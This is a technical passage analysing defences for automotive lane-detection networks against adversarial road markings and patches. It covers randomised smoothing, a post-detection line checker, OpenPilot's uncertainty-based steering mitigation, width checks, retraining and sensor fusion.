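Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee for networks that are too large to verify exactly. *Auto-ART* credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing it as a method for certifying robustness to L2 perturbations. It turns one classification into a vote. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. If that label has probability p in a two-way decision, no perturbation with an L2 length below

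R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.25, it takes these values:

| Majority probability p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius R | 0 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

At p = 0.5 the vote is tied, so the smallest change could decide it. At higher values, a small perturbation can't reverse the vote because the noisy copies of the original image overlap heavily with those of the changed image, and the classifier gives identical copies the same label.

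Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error, with the error rate written as 1 − p. For the vote, the formula gives a guarantee, because a flat boundary is the worst case. For a given p, no other boundary shape allows a shorter perturbation to bring the vote down to one half.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the system has to estimate a lower limit from a sample. If the allowed chance of overstating p is one in 1,000, then even 100 noisy copies that all get the same label only establish that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.375. With 1,000 matching labels, the radius rises to 0.62. At 20 frames a second, 1,000 copies per frame would require 20,000 passes through the network every second.

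An L2 radius of 0.32 allows very little change to a camera image. Spread evenly over a greyscale picture of 1280 by 960 pixels, it allows a change of 0.0003 per pixel, less than a tenth of a brightness step. A perturbation confined to a few pixels can change each one more. If each changes by 12 brightness steps, as with one of the best Tesla markings, the radius allows 46 pixels to change. A strip 1 cm wide from 5 to 15 m ahead would cover about 250 pixels, assuming a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.4 m above the road. Changing all of them by 12 steps would give an L2 norm of about 0.74, more than twice the radius.

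White stickers and sunlight change the image by far more than the certified radius. The 12 cm stripe of light in the earlier calculation had an L2 norm of about 14. To certify a radius of 14, even with p = 0.999, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of about 4.5 times the full range from black to white, and no detector could find a lane line under that much noise.

The certificate also does not show that the label is correct. Stickers on the road are part of the image that the system classifies, so if the detector confidently detects a lane there, smoothing can certify that no small digital change would remove it. The formula covers one two-way decision, while a lane detector makes thousands per frame and then fits lines to the results. A guarantee for each pixel would not directly limit how far the fitted line, or the car, could move.

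### Checking each line after detection

Some defences for lane systems leave the detector unchanged and check its output. In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021) added a second, much smaller network that judges whether each detected line is real. They tested it with LaneNet, the detector from *Towards End-to-End Lane Detection*.

1. Fit a cubic curve to the points of the detected line.
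2. At each point on the curve, take a short row of pixels at a right angle to it.
3. Stack these rows into a straight strip of 128 by 40 pixels, which removes the effects of perspective and bends.
4. Classify the strip as real or fake with a three-layer network.

The checking network was trained on strips taken along real lines and along false curves that started on a real line and then veered away. The training was also adversarial, with a heavier penalty for accepting a fake. A purely linear network was too simple for the task and accepted 88 to 97 per cent of the fake lines.

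Xu and colleagues tested three kinds of digital attack. The first could change every pixel by up to 8/255. The second could change the pixels in a 100-by-100 square by any amount, and the third could do the same in a square that shrank with distance, as a patch about 3 feet (0.9 m) wide on the road would. They also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it. This attacker first made LaneNet report the desired line, then searched for a change to the strip that would fool the checking network and copied that change back into the picture.

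The table shows the share of fake lines that the check accepted at four thresholds. Each threshold rejects a different share of real lines.

| Real lines rejected | Faint change, attacker unaware | Faint change, attacker aware | Fixed square, attacker aware | Road patch, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
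| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Xu and colleagues' measurements show the threshold trade-off. They emphasise the setting at which the check wrongly rejects 5 per cent of genuine lines and stops more than 90 per cent of fakes. With the check running, the system processed 27 frames a second, down from 29.8, so at two lines per frame it would wrongly reject an average of 2.7 lines a second. At a 1 per cent error rate, it would still wrongly reject about one line every two seconds, and the informed attacker would get half of the faint-change fakes through. Since real attacks are rare, almost every rejection in normal driving would be a false alarm.

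The patch results are also less impressive than they look. The patches changed LaneNet's output only near the patch and usually failed to create the whole line the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues still took each strip along that intended line rather than along what LaneNet detected, so much of each strip probably showed bare road, which is easy to reject.

The informed attack was probably not the strongest possible. Its second stage ignored any effect on LaneNet, and repeating both stages up to four times made it less successful, with only 4.4 per cent of fakes accepted. Xu and colleagues ran the stages separately because they could not compute gradients through the step that makes the strip, and they left a fully differentiable attack to future work. An attacker may be able to avoid this problem simply by keeping the intended curve fixed. That step then only moves pixels to new positions,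 so the attacker could combine the gradients from both networks and optimise against them together.

The check also has little to detect if the false line looks like paint. The fake lines it was trained on veered away from the real ones, mostly over unmarked road, so it may mainly have learned to check for paint along the curve. White stickers or a stripe of sunlight could therefore pass, but Xu and colleagues tested neither. The check also can't restore a hidden line. In the faint-change attack, LaneNet detected none of the real lines, so rejecting the fakes would leave the car with no lines at all. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't say what the car should do then.

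### Steering more cautiously when confidence drops

The defence in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* changes how OpenPilot uses a doubtful lane. The researchers noticed that the network's confidence in the lane lines fell sharply as the car approached a dirty road patch. When confidence drops below a threshold, the modified software does the following:

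1. It runs the network 20 times, each time randomly switching off units at a rate of 20 per cent, and measures how much the 192 points on each line vary. This method is called Monte Carlo dropout. The software adds this variance to the one that the network predicts from noise in the data. Standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 m, for example, combine to 0.5 m.
2. It moves each lane line inwards by one standard deviation, which leaves a narrow, roughly triangular area that is probably safe.
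3. It keeps the last seven outputs, covering 0.35 seconds, and uses the most confident one.
4. It mixes a cautious path through the safe area with OpenPilot's usual path, in proportion to the confidence c: path = (1 − c) · cautious + c · usual.
5. It brakes if the car is going too fast.

Suppose the usual path is 2 m to the left at some distance ahead, the cautious path is 0.2 m to the left, and the confidence is 0.3. The car then aims 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.74 m to the left. The attack still affects the steering, but much less.

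In the simulator, the car drove at 20 m/s towards patches at three distances, with 25 to 100 per cent of their pixels open to change. The car strayed 0.8 to 1.2 m from its path with the original software and 0.1 to 0.4 m with the modified version. A deviation of 0.4 m is safe on a motorway but exceeds the 0.285 m limit that Sato and colleagues used for local roads. In a test on a recorded motorway drive, the deviation fell by 66.8 per cent even though the researchers could not change the car's speed, so braking doesn't explain the whole improvement.

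The study used the existing patch attack from Sato and colleagues and reported no test against an attacker who knew about the defence. OpenPilot's confidence is an output of the network, so a white-box attacker could add a term to the objective that rewards high confidence, and the defence might then never switch on. The patch might have to bend the lane less as a result, but only a test could show how much less. The stored outputs offer limited protection because a patch can mislead the network for longer than 0.35 seconds.

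An attacker could also try to trigger the defence on purpose. When the network's confidence falls below the threshold, the software can apply maximum braking, which may be dangerous in fast traffic. Lowering that confidence may be easier than bending the detected lane. The study reports stable confidence in ordinary driving, but not how often worn paint or deep shadow would make the car brake unnecessarily.

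### Thin lines, retraining and other sensors

Jing and colleagues proposed three untested defences: rejecting abnormally thin lines, retraining the detector on perturbed images, and combining the camera with other sensors.

A width check would need little computation and should work against the reported markings. All five were between 1 and 5 cm wide, and painted lines are usually at least 10 cm, so a minimum of 8 cm would have ruled out all five markings. The software would have to measure width in the camera image, because a thin mark can produce a broad line in the lane confidence map. It would also have to measure close to the car, because marks look narrower with distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1 cm strip is 2 pixels wide at 5 m and a 10 cm line is 20, but at 50 m they are only 0.2 and 2 pixels wide.

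An attacker who knew about the check could use a marking 8 cm wide. Jing and colleagues found that a 20 cm marking also produced a lane, so nothing suggests that wider markings would fail. But an 8 cm strip covers eight times as many pixels as a 1 cm strip of the same length, and a driver is more likely to notice it. The check can't stop the attack, but the attacker would have to use a marking that people might also take for a lane line. The check could also reject real lines that wear or snow has narrowed, and it wouldn't protect against broad stripes of sunlight or a patch that bends real lines.

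Retraining on images with these markings, labelled "not a lane", is a form of adversarial training in which the inner maximum is taken only over the markings' shape, position and brightness. This search is far more manageable than one over every pixel. Trying ten values for each of the five numbers in the main Tesla search gives 100,000 combinations per picture, so developers could test a coarse grid on a sample of scenes instead of relying on PGD. The result would still cover only that family of markings. Retraining can also cause new errors, as Chen and colleagues may have found with their distance estimates. If Tesla's detector did learn to complete broken lines from damaged paint, teaching it to ignore faint marks could make it miss worn lines. A fair test would report how many real lines the detector misses as well as how many fake ones it rejects.

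Additional sensors can improve the trade-off between false and missed lines. Suppose two independent detectors each report 9 per cent of false marks as lines and miss 9 per cent of real lines, as in the threshold table at 0. If the car accepts only lines that both detect, it accepts 0.8 per cent of false marks and misses 17 per cent of real lines. A single detector with a threshold high enough to match that false-mark rate would miss 39 per cent of real lines. If the car instead accepts any line that either detector reports, it accepts 17 per cent of false marks and misses 0.8 per cent of real lines. Under this second rule, an attacker can create a false line by fooling one detector but must fool both to hide a real one.

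The advantage depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. Two cameras looking at the same sticker would probably both report a lane marking. Radar can't detect flat paint. Lidar can detect differences in how strongly a surface reflects its pulses, but a reflective sticker might fool it too. A stored map would be a more independent check at the Tesla junction, because it could show that the supposed lane led into oncoming traffic. At roadworks, though, the map might be out of date and the camera correct.
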